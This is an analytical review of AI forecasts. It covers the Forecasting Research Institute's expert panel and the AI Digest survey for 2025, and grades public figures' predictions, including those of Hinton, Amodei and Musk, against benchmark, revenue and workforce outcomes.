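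titotal replied that a single number can't separate someone's view of AI from their view of the panel. A forecaster might say 50% because AI progress is uncertain, or because the panelists will answer at random. titotal suggested asking for the forecaster's own probability first, and then for one or two predictions about the panel that the institute could score. That seems clearly better to me, though it makes a long survey longer.

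Karger also thought the error had little effect on the report, since several pieces of evidence support each of its main findings. titotal largely accepted this. The error matters most for the finding that experts expect slower progress than AI company leaders do, because the scenario question was the closest match to those leaders' predictions.

Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario was too ambitious to be the lowest option. It includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, while forecasters on Metaculus didn't expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. Panelists who expected less progress could choose "slow" as the nearest match, so the 28% covers everything from that scenario down to no progress.

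### When the panel expects AGI

The eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, included a question about AGI that also depends on a panel vote. This time the institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists, and for the year in which that will happen if it does (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

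To count as AGI, a commercially available system must meet two conditions:

- In every primarily non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

(A footnote to the post summarises this as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which isn't quite the same.)

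Unlike Metaculus' two questions, this one includes no specific test, such as playing a video game or assembling a model car. The word "every" is still demanding, since one office job that AI couldn't do would delay AGI under this definition. Nobody could run a formal test across all occupations, so the institute needs some kind of vote.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree before 2100. If it does, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

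If AGI arrives this century, experts think there is a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050. The median expert thinks arrival this century is 80% likely, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, rather than 50%.

| Year | Chance by then, if it happens before 2100 | Approximate overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

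The unconditional chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the unconditional median is around 2057.

These figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions, and the expert with the median answer to one may not have the median answer to the other. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 100%, 80% and 40%, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it comes before 2100, at 30%, 50% and 80% respectively. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But each expert's overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 30%, 40% and 32%, with a median of 32%. Multiplying the medians works better when the people most confident that AGI will come also expect it soonest. That seems the more natural pattern, so 40% is probably not far off.

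The panel's forecast is much later than Metaculus' latest median of November 2030 for general AI, though the two definitions have little in common. The panel is also forecasting a vote that may never take place. The institute has committed to at least three years of surveys, but the middle half of the median expert's dates runs from 2039 to 2065. Somebody would have to keep the panel going for decades, with mostly new members, and today's forecasters can't know who those members will be or how strictly they will read the definition.

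Superforecasters seem to consider AGI by mid-century much more likely than they did in 2022. In the tournament, they gave a 20.5% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. By the same rough calculation, the superforecasters on LEAP gave about 40% by 2047. The judge and many of the forecasters are different, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

### Forecasts that reality has overtaken

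Most of the panel's questions have resolution dates in 2030 or later, but a few short-range questions have already reached theirs. AI progress has also already exceeded some of the forecasts.

| Question | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score in 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33%, soon after the survey closed |
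| METR time horizon by the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI, end of 2025 | About 4% | 5.7% |

FrontierMath is a benchmark of problems that might take a mathematics PhD student several days. In the first wave, 23% of experts and 6% of the public gave median forecasts of at least 90% by 2030. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, was more optimistic than most and predicted 32% by the end of 2026. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025. The experts were closer than the public, but AI still passed their forecast for 2030 more than four years early. (The median expert also gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve,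 a Millennium Prize problem by 2040.)

LiveCodeBench Pro tests AI on difficult programming problems. In the fourth wave, which ended on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then reached 33% almost at once, which guaranteed that the 2026 question would resolve at 33% or higher. Todd gives 53% as the best score at the end of 2025.

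The size of this miss is a little misleading. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% is five correct answers and 14% is about two. When the survey began, four models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two that no model had solved before. Even so, the experts had expected AI to take five years to get that far.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the software tasks an AI can complete, based on the time a human expert would need. The panel forecast the longest task length at which any model would reach an 80% success rate by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the eighth wave opened. Three days before the wave closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so a few panelists may have answered with this result in mind.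 The final answer can't be lower than that result, so the public's median was already too low in May. The other two groups' medians were less than half an hour above it, with more than seven months left in the year. Todd had predicted six hours, which he thought was on track in October.

Panelists also forecast when the same measure would reach eight hours. Superforecasters said 2028, experts 2030 and the public 2037. The record had just doubled, and going from three hours to eight takes less than one and a half doublings, so the public's date already looks late.

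The forecasters also underestimated the share of US work hours that AI would assist, but they had been given a baseline that was too low. The institute had told them that the share was 2% in November 2024, a figure from an early version of an economics paper. The economists later revised their estimate to a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. Panelists who answered 4% therefore overestimated the growth, because they expected the share to double and it rose by roughly 40%, from about 4.1% to 5.7%.

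Counting these results as five underestimates out of five would also be unfair, because a forecast for 2030 can prove too low at any time but can't prove too high until 2030. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026, for example, may prove too high, but it was still open in October. This bias from early grading can't explain a benchmark score that arrived four years early, though. Most forecasters also expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, which Todd considers correct so far.

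Todd gives two reasons why his own forecasts were too low, and these may also apply to other panelists. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he often guessed a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued. He had also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. In the early stages, a rise from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, so a low score can become a high one quickly.

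### How the groups changed their minds

In the first three waves, the public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of the forecasts that could be compared. Superforecasters were close to the experts and slightly more cautious. The four kinds of expert hardly differed. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of fields, 32 were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 20. This counts against the popular idea that economists are sceptical and industry staff are enthusiastic, but groups of 60 to 120 people are too small to reveal modest differences.

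The eighth wave repeated a question from the first, nine months earlier, about how important AI will be by 2040. It uses the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. These are the average levels that people expected, among those who answered both times:

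| Group | Wave 1 (summer 2025) | Wave 8 (spring 2026) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters changed their forecasts the most, which halved their distance from the experts. In the first wave, they most often chose "technology of the decade" as the most likely level, and in the eighth they most often chose "technology of the century". They may have reacted more strongly to the same news or seen the experts' answers, which the institute had published between the two waves.

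About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one. Very little happened in those nine months to make AI seem less important, so some of the movement is probably noise from people answering a vague question again. A survey that drew a new sample each time couldn't show these individual changes.

The published medians also don't show the reasons behind the forecasts. In the fifth wave, panelists forecast when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's own test of forecasting ability. The superforecasters' median was 2028, earlier than the experts' 2030 and the public's 2033, and the institute called them the most "bullish" group. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that many of them had written that such a win would mean little. The human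 score dates from 2024, many questions are about weather, sports and financial data, and the institute tests so many AI systems that one might pass by luck. Good Judgment has an interest in this argument because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the written explanations support it. By September 2026 the institute considered the best models close to superforecasters in accuracy, according to its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

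### Forecasts with conditions attached

In the ninth and tenth waves, from May to July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for many forecasts twice, once assuming slow AI progress by 2030 and once assuming rapid progress. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gives a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. In the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects American life expectancy in 2100 to be 85 years in the slow case and 95 in the rapid one.

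This format shows how much of the disagreement about risks and benefits comes from disagreement about the pace of AI progress. The forecasts are harder to score, because at most one of the two conditions will come true, and forecasts that assume the other can't be checked. If progress is moderate, neither set can be checked.

The ninth wave also included a question that nearly resolved two days after the survey closed. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute ruled that this did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

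## The AI Digest survey of forecasts for 2025

Many of LEAP's questions run to 2030 or beyond, so grading the panel will take years. Forecasts for a single year are quicker to check. At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website of explainers and demos about AI, collected forecasts for 2025 with the AI Futures Project, which later wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research. The organisers have settled ten of the survey's eleven questions. The subject of the other question ceased to exist partway through the year.

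### Who took part

The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents after filtering. The organisers advertised it on X, to their mailing list and through their own contacts. Several well-known AI forecasters posted their answers, which may have brought in some of their followers.

In Epoch AI's analysis of the results, 73% of respondents said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and 80% of those had five years or less, so only about 15% of all respondents had more than five years. Half the respondents gave at least a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and 90% did so for 2040. Three quarters gave a more than 10% chance that HLMI would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

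The 2030 date isn't quite comparable with the 2047 date that AI Impacts got from published researchers, because AI Digest asked about every *cognitive* task, which excludes physical work such as folding laundry and wiring houses. Even so, AI Digest's respondents clearly expected AI sooner than most researchers did.

The results therefore show how well one fairly young and worried community forecasts, and are little evidence about AI researchers in general. The community is still useful to test because its members seemed the most likely to overestimate AI progress in 2025, so their underestimates are more surprising than their overestimates.

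### Five benchmarks

Each respondent gave a median for each quantity, and the organisers took the median of those medians. The starting values below are the ones respondents saw at first.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Starting value | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real problems in Python software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
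| Cybench | Professional hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The survey's forecasts were much more accurate than those from the 2022 tournament, whose participants greatly underestimated AI benchmark results, but the survey's respondents only had to predict one year ahead.

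The two near-perfect forecasts are a little less impressive than they first appear. On RE-Bench, the code a model starts with scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1. Google's Gemini 3 Pro achieved the final score of 1.13 on five of the seven problems. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if tested, which would mean the forecast was too low.

The FrontierMath forecast was right partly by luck. About three weeks into the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of 24%, when the previous record was 2%. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (Lifland, 2026) reports that 138 of the 413 people on the leaderboard forecast before the announcement and 275 after it. The early group's median for the end of 2025 was about 30 points too low, and o3 had passed it before 2025 began. The later group's median was about 10 points too high, so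 the combined forecast came within a point of the actual result. The later group also started from an inflated figure, because the 24% was OpenAI's own result, and Epoch AI, whose tests settled the question, never got more than 18.7% from o3.

Respondents' big miss was on Cybench, where their forecast was too low. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that respondents left and suggests two causes. Some respondents cited the difficulty of the tasks instead of extrapolating the trend. Others expected AI companies to keep quiet about high scores, since a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. Binksmith and colleagues add that they had told respondents the record was 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1. If respondents had added to the correct figure the 27 points they added to 35%, they would have forecast 72%, and the miss would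 have been half as large.

The forecast for SWE-Bench Verified was too high, and there was again confusion about the starting figure. OpenAI had reported 71.7% for o3, but the organisers didn't count this result because the model had five attempts at each problem, and a working programmer can't check five attempts against hidden tests. Under their rules, the record at the end of December was 62%. Some respondents still started from 72%, and others from 55%, because the organisers took several weeks to update the figures on the survey page.

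The test itself may also have held scores down. Epoch AI doubted this, because other analyses had found errors in only 5–10% of the problems and the many models it had tested had together solved 87%. OpenAI later published an audit, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), in which engineers reviewed 138 problems that o3 often failed. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. Most of these flaws were tests that reject correct solutions. A model that failed all 82 and solved everything else would score about 84%, not far above the actual 80.9%. But OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the solutions in training, which pushes scores up. The 88% forecast could have been a reasonable estimate of how well AI would code but too high for this test.

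Epoch AI first reported an OSWorld outcome of 66.3% and called the forecast of 60% fairly close, but later corrected the outcome to 72.6%. This doubled the error from 6.3 points to 12.6. The forecast now looks like a second clear underestimate, with a larger error than the one for SWE-Bench Verified. The correction also moved AI's score from below the 72.4% that computer science students had scored to just above it, but the comparison is loose because OSWorld's maintainers had changed most of the tasks in the meantime.

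### Revenue and public concern

Respondents made their largest error in forecasting the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. Annualised revenue is one month's revenue times twelve. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

The organisers had given a starting figure of $4.7 billion, but OpenAI's portion of that dated from August 2024. By December the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure. Applying the same multiple to the December figure gives about $22 billion, so the outdated starting figure explains roughly 40% of the error. The rest arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year, whereas many respondents had written that they expected it to double or triple.

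Epoch AI also considered whether people had confused annualised revenue with the total for the year, which would be lower. Of 33 written explanations, nine clearly used annualised figures, two used the total, and 22 were too vague to tell, so this confusion probably wasn't the main cause of the low forecasts. A very small group forecast the same questions in Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, where they could keep updating their answers. Late in the year, they still expected only $20.6 billion.

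Respondents overestimated how much public concern about AI would grow. The polling company Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, and under 0.5% of answers in 2024 fell into its category for computers and advancing technology. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 2%, but the outcome was about 0.6%. Some respondents had expected job losses and safety worries to make AI a major public issue, while many others probably picked a small round number.

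Respondents could also add a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For revenue, only 58% of these ranges contained it, compared with 87% for RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Verified and 70% for Cybench. The average over all seven quantities was about 77%, which is decent calibration. However, only a minority of respondents gave ranges, and there were only seven outcomes.

### OpenAI's vanishing risk levels

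Four questions were about OpenAI's risk ratings of its models. Under its 2023 rules, the company rated each model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk, before counting any safeguards. Respondents gave the probability that each rating would go up by the end of 2025.

| Risk area | Change | Median probability | Settled as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
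| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | No answer |

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the rules with a new *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI decided that persuasion didn't fit, and announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would deal with it in other ways, such as restricting the use of its products for political campaigning. It also dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, split model autonomy into three parts, and separated nuclear and radiological risks from chemical and biological ones.

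After that, nobody could find out whether a model would have earned a "high" rating for persuasion. The questions on cybersecurity and autonomy could still be resolved only because two OpenAI models had reached "medium" before April, while that rating still existed.

In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected to settle the CBRN question as ambiguous, because OpenAI no longer rated that category, but they later settled it as Yes. Epoch AI writes that GPT-5.2 seems to have met the old standard, which included giving people with basic training meaningful help in creating a CBRN threat. Epoch AI's view seems fair to me, since the new "high" level for biological and chemical risks is worded much like that part of the old standard. But the question was whether OpenAI would *report* a high CBRN score by 31 December, and the literal answer is No, as it is for persuasion. Metaculus' *Will an AI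 system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st*, a copy of the CBRN question, was still open in July 2026, with a forecast of 10%.

The score depends heavily on how the two disputed questions were resolved. With the actual resolutions, the median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% on every question. If the CBRN question had been resolved as ambiguous, the average would be 0.14. If both disputed questions had resolved No, it would be 0.13.

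Lifland decided how the questions resolved and chose the scoring method. He had little discretion in resolving the benchmark questions but a lot in resolving the CBRN question. He had also taken the survey himself, so he kept his name off the leaderboard. Three named colleagues from the AI Futures Project came 10th, 16th and 41st.

### Short and long timelines

People who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, but Epoch AI found almost no difference in the two groups' accuracy on the benchmarks. The average accuracy score was −0.014 for the group expecting HLMI by 2030 and 0.059 for the other group. Higher scores are better, and individual scores on the leaderboard range from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would appear about 39% of the time.

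Respondents were about right on benchmarks, and those with later dates for HLMI were just as accurate as the rest. Their accuracy therefore supports the later dates as much as the median date of 2030, although Lifland remarks that a naive reading would put AI on track for 2030.

Benchmark forecasts may not show where forecasters disagree. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades. They differ mainly over how much benchmark progress means. Someone who thinks a model could do very well on all five benchmarks and still be a poor employee could forecast the scores perfectly and still expect HLMI in 2050. RE-Bench, for instance, consists of well-defined problems with quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves huge codebases and many jobs running at once.

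Revenue bears more directly on the disagreement about timelines than benchmark scores do, because customers pay for AI that is useful to them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has said that models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines predict. The benchmark results fit his claim about impressiveness. The revenue result counts against his claim about usefulness, since even this optimistic group expected only half of what the companies earned. But this is one number from one year, and high sales of a coding assistant don't show that AI will soon do every job.

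### Ajeya Cotra's entries and the survey for 2026

Cotra, whose biological anchors model carried the most weight in Epoch AI's earlier review of timelines, came third in the survey. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she reviewed the forecasts she had entered a week before the o3 announcement. They were too high for nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, and her revenue forecast of $17 billion was far too low. She notes that this is the opposite of the usual view, which is that people underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate how useful AI will be.

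At first she blamed her error on misreading the question as being about total revenue for 2025, which did turn out to be close to $17 billion. But she then realised that she must have got her number by multiplying the organisers' baseline, so the misreading hadn't affected it. She now suspects that the error came from the baseline being low.

Cotra forecast that AI companies' revenue would reach $110 billion by the end of 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July. She also forecast that the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, would rise from 154 to 169. Her third forecast was a METR time horizon of 24 hours at a 50% success rate, rather than the 80% that LEAP uses. The record was about five hours when she made the forecast in January. Within weeks METR, where Cotra now works, estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time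 horizon at around 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours. She wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her 24-hour forecast already looked much too conservative, and guessed over 100 hours instead.

She had also listed five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026, and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. In August she graded all ten in Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models. Among the easier tasks, AI had clearly finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, and could probably make a cheap visual novel. It was unclear whether AI could organise a child's birthday party, and it seemed close to making a coherent four-minute video. None of the harder tasks was clearly done. AI had proved theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal, but people doubted that it could write the paper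 well enough, so she called that task beaten "in spirit". AI was still far from being able to plan a wedding for 100 guests.

Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Grading early biases the result slightly toward that conclusion. She also points out that she chose tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI.

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a new survey in January 2026, with questions about benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI helps the people who use it. It closed eight days after Lifland announced it, which left much less time for a new model to make the starting figures out of date. The forecasts are for the end of 2026, so the organisers can't grade the full set until then.

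## Scorecards of predictions by public figures

Company leaders and famous scientists seldom answer surveys like AI Digest's. Several websites and bloggers instead collect their predictions from interviews and posts, and mark them right or wrong.

In early September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed 11 predictions. It had given verdicts on five, one of which was a hit. That one-in-five hit rate depends partly on which predictions the editors chose, when they graded them and how they interpreted each speaker, so it is not a reliable measure of how often prominent people are right about AI.

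### Who gets onto the list

The Ledger's editors log what they call the "loudest" public predictions about AI. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) includes only failures. Jessica Taylor grades old forecasts and gathers new ones every year on LessWrong, including in *2025 in AI predictions*. She calls her collection a "convenience sample" and prefers specific, near-term predictions because she can check them sooner.

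| Collection | What gets in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forecast Ledger | The "loudest" predictions | 1 hit out of 5 settled |
| Keenable, by person | One missed deadline per person | 23 misses by 23 people |
| Keenable, by statement | Every missed deadline its editors found and could document | 44 misses by 30 people |
| Taylor, predictions about 2025 | Whatever she came across, mostly specific | 1 correct and 1 partly correct out of 12 |

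Predictions usually get attention because they are surprising. A scorecard would therefore leave out a 2024 prediction that AI would write slightly more code in 2025, even though it was correct.

Keenable lists only failed predictions, and its editors say the list is not a census. Elon Musk accounts for one of the 23 misses in the version that counts people and six of the 44 in the version that counts statements. Neither version shows how often he is wrong, because six misses could come from ten predictions or from several hundred.

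Only two of the 44 statements were too pessimistic. The roboticist Rodney Brooks expected the deep-learning era to end by 2020, and Hubert Dreyfus underestimated chess programs in the 1960s. The imbalance surely reflects some real tendency to expect AI too soon, but it also arises because sceptics set fewer deadlines. A prediction that machines will never understand language, for example, has no date to miss, so it can't be included in Keenable's list.

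Of the ten predictions about 2025 that Taylor marked as false or mostly false, nine overestimated AI, and the tenth, her own from 2023, underestimated it. She points out a selection effect, since people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to think that AI will soon be impressive. AI Digest's survey about the same year gave nearly the opposite impression, because respondents' forecasts were too low on several benchmarks and far too low on revenue.

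Eliezer Yudkowsky's score depends heavily on each scorecard's rules for including predictions. He has a perfect record in the Ledger, including its only hit. On Keenable's longer list he has no hits and three misses, one of them a 1999 prediction about nanotechnology.

### Grading before the deadlines have passed

Suppose ten people each predict AGI by the end of a different year, from 2025 to 2034. Their results on a scorecard depend on when somebody fills it in.

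| Time of grading | Settled | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026, no AGI yet | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| End of 2028, no AGI yet | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| The day AGI arrives, in 2029 | 10 | 6 | 4 |

Until AGI arrives, this scorecard can contain only misses, however good the forecasters are. When it does, the hit rate will go from 0% to 60% in a day, because everyone who named 2029 or later will be right. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2034, all ten forecasters will be wrong.

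Most scorecards record only whether the predicted event happened by the deadline. In the final score, the person who said 2034 therefore gets a hit despite being about five years out, while the person who said 2028 gets a miss for being out by a year or less. Recording the error in years would be fairer.

The real lists have the same problem. All five of the Ledger's settled predictions had target dates of 2025 or earlier. Among the open ones, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, predicted AGI in five to ten years, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun predicted human-level AI in about a decade. The Ledger marks three of its six open forecasts as "on track" but sensibly leaves them out of the hit rate.

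Taylor's list of predictions made during 2025 has about seventy entries. She filed sixteen of them under 2026, so in January 2027 she will be able to grade fewer than a quarter of the list. Those sixteen include many of the boldest predictions, such as a claim that there is "zero chance" of not reaching AGI by the end of the year. Andrew Ng's view that AGI is decades away is filed under 2045.

### Hinton on radiologists

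In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists and that it was "completely obvious" deep learning would do better than them within five years. A trainee doctor writing in The New Republic also quotes his next sentence: "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that two other leading AI researchers were on stage and neither objected.

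The Ledger's quotation leaves out the ten years, as does *Geoffrey Hinton*, an entry in Boys Who Cried AI, an archive of failed predictions. The entry gives the predicted arrival as 2021. Keenable cites the archive as its evidence that the prediction failed.

Both the Ledger and the archive grade Hinton's prediction by the number of radiologists. The Ledger checks whether AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021, and cites a rise in the American workforce from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* adds that the Mayo Clinic has 55% more radiologists than in 2016. The Ledger's most prominent number, 25.7%, is projected growth from 2023 to 2055, so it can't show what happened by 2021.

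But Hinton's prediction was about how well software would read scans. A hospital could have software that reads scans better than any doctor and still hire more radiologists because it does more scans, the law requires a doctor's signature, or radiologists do other work. A reader replying to *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* mentions image-guided surgery, which is much harder to automate than reading scans. Headcount and shortages are a good test of Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, and that advice was clearly bad. Testing his prediction would require comparing software with radiologists on the same scans, and the Ledger cites no such comparison.

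I think "missed" is still the right verdict for the five-year version, mainly because Hinton agrees. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he said in May 2025 that he had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that he put the error at about a factor of three, which would move the date to around 2031. The Ledger and Keenable graded him before the ten-year version came due in November 2026.

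### Amodei on 90% of the code

On 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted when AI would be writing 90% of code: "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in twelve months "we may be" in a world where AI writes essentially all of it. Both statements are in the transcript, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). The Ledger marks the 90% prediction as missed. Keenable's longer list counts both statements as misses, although Amodei hedged the second with "may".

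Amodei didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it. About seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined the claim on the charitable assumption that he meant code at Anthropic. It estimated that AI wrote around 50% of the code merged into a shared codebase, and probably closer to 90% of all code if single-use scripts are also counted.

Other measures differ far more:

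- In January 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding tool, on the share across the company.
- The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* gives Google's own figures for code that AI generates and engineers then review.
- DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) averages developers' own estimates at more than 400 companies, counting code that people didn't substantially rewrite.
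- Nesbitt (2026), in *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages*, counted changes to 5,682 important open-source projects that openly declared AI involvement. This is a minimum, since many people don't declare it.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 50% of merged lines (October 2025) | "Pretty much 100%" (January 2026) |
| Google, new code | 50% (autumn 2025) | 75% (2026) |
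| DX, 400 companies | 27.4% (first quarter of 2026) | 51.9% (second quarter of 2026) |
| Open-source changes declaring AI | 0.48% (August 2025) | 5.32% (July 2026) |

Amodei missed his September 2025 deadline on nearly all of these measures. He was probably a few months late if he meant only Anthropic, but if he meant all professional programming, AI was still well short of 90% in the middle of 2026. Keenable's evidence is that large companies put the share at 25–30%, which is close to Google's figure for October 2024 and looks too low for September 2025.

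Redwood Research also tried to turn the remark into a probability. If "three to six months" meant a median of four and a half months, Amodei was giving roughly a 65% chance that the prediction would come true within six months. That gives him a Brier score of 0.42, which is poor but much better than the 1 he would have received had he predicted it with certainty.

Redwood Research was more troubled by what Amodei said afterwards. In October 2025 he told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then, when pressed, that it was true "on many teams". Early in 2026, in Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said it had happened "at least at some places". He called it a very weak criterion, explaining that people had misunderstood him to mean that companies would no longer need 90% of their software engineers.

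Taylor graded the claim "false in the relevant sense" and wrote that the number of lines isn't a relevant metric. In *Dario Amodei*, a discussion of that verdict, a reader asked whether it was clear that Amodei hadn't meant something like lines. Counting lines seems to me the most natural reading. The number of lines is a bad measure of usefulness, but a grader who substitutes a better one is grading a different prediction.

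Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) revisited Amodei's prediction a year later and concluded that his main error was making it sound too simple. AI was probably writing more than 90% of new lines of code by then, but much of that was software that nobody would otherwise have written. If programmers still write 100 lines by hand and AI adds 900 lines of small tools, AI has written 90% of the code without replacing anyone.

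Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, examines a similar problem with Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. AI code can be wordier, and some of it is barely useful. In an earlier METR trial, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents had multiplied a researcher's output by about 2.5, though colleagues disagreed.

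### Musk on AI smarter than any human

On 8 April 2024 Musk gave an interview to Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's wealth fund. *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) quotes his guess that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". BusinessLIVE (2024) reports that in the same interview he defined AGI as smarter than the smartest human and expected it "probably next year, within two years". The first quote implies a deadline of about December 2025, and the second implies April 2026. The Ledger uses the end of 2025 and marks the prediction as missed.

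The choice of deadline probably doesn't change the verdict, but the meaning of "smarter" might. Taylor grades a similar statement by Musk as mostly false, but notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. Ajeya Cotra judged in August 2026 that AI could solve the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad but was far from being able to plan a large wedding. If Musk meant better than every person at everything, he was clearly wrong. He might have a case on some narrower test of reasoning, but he didn't name one.

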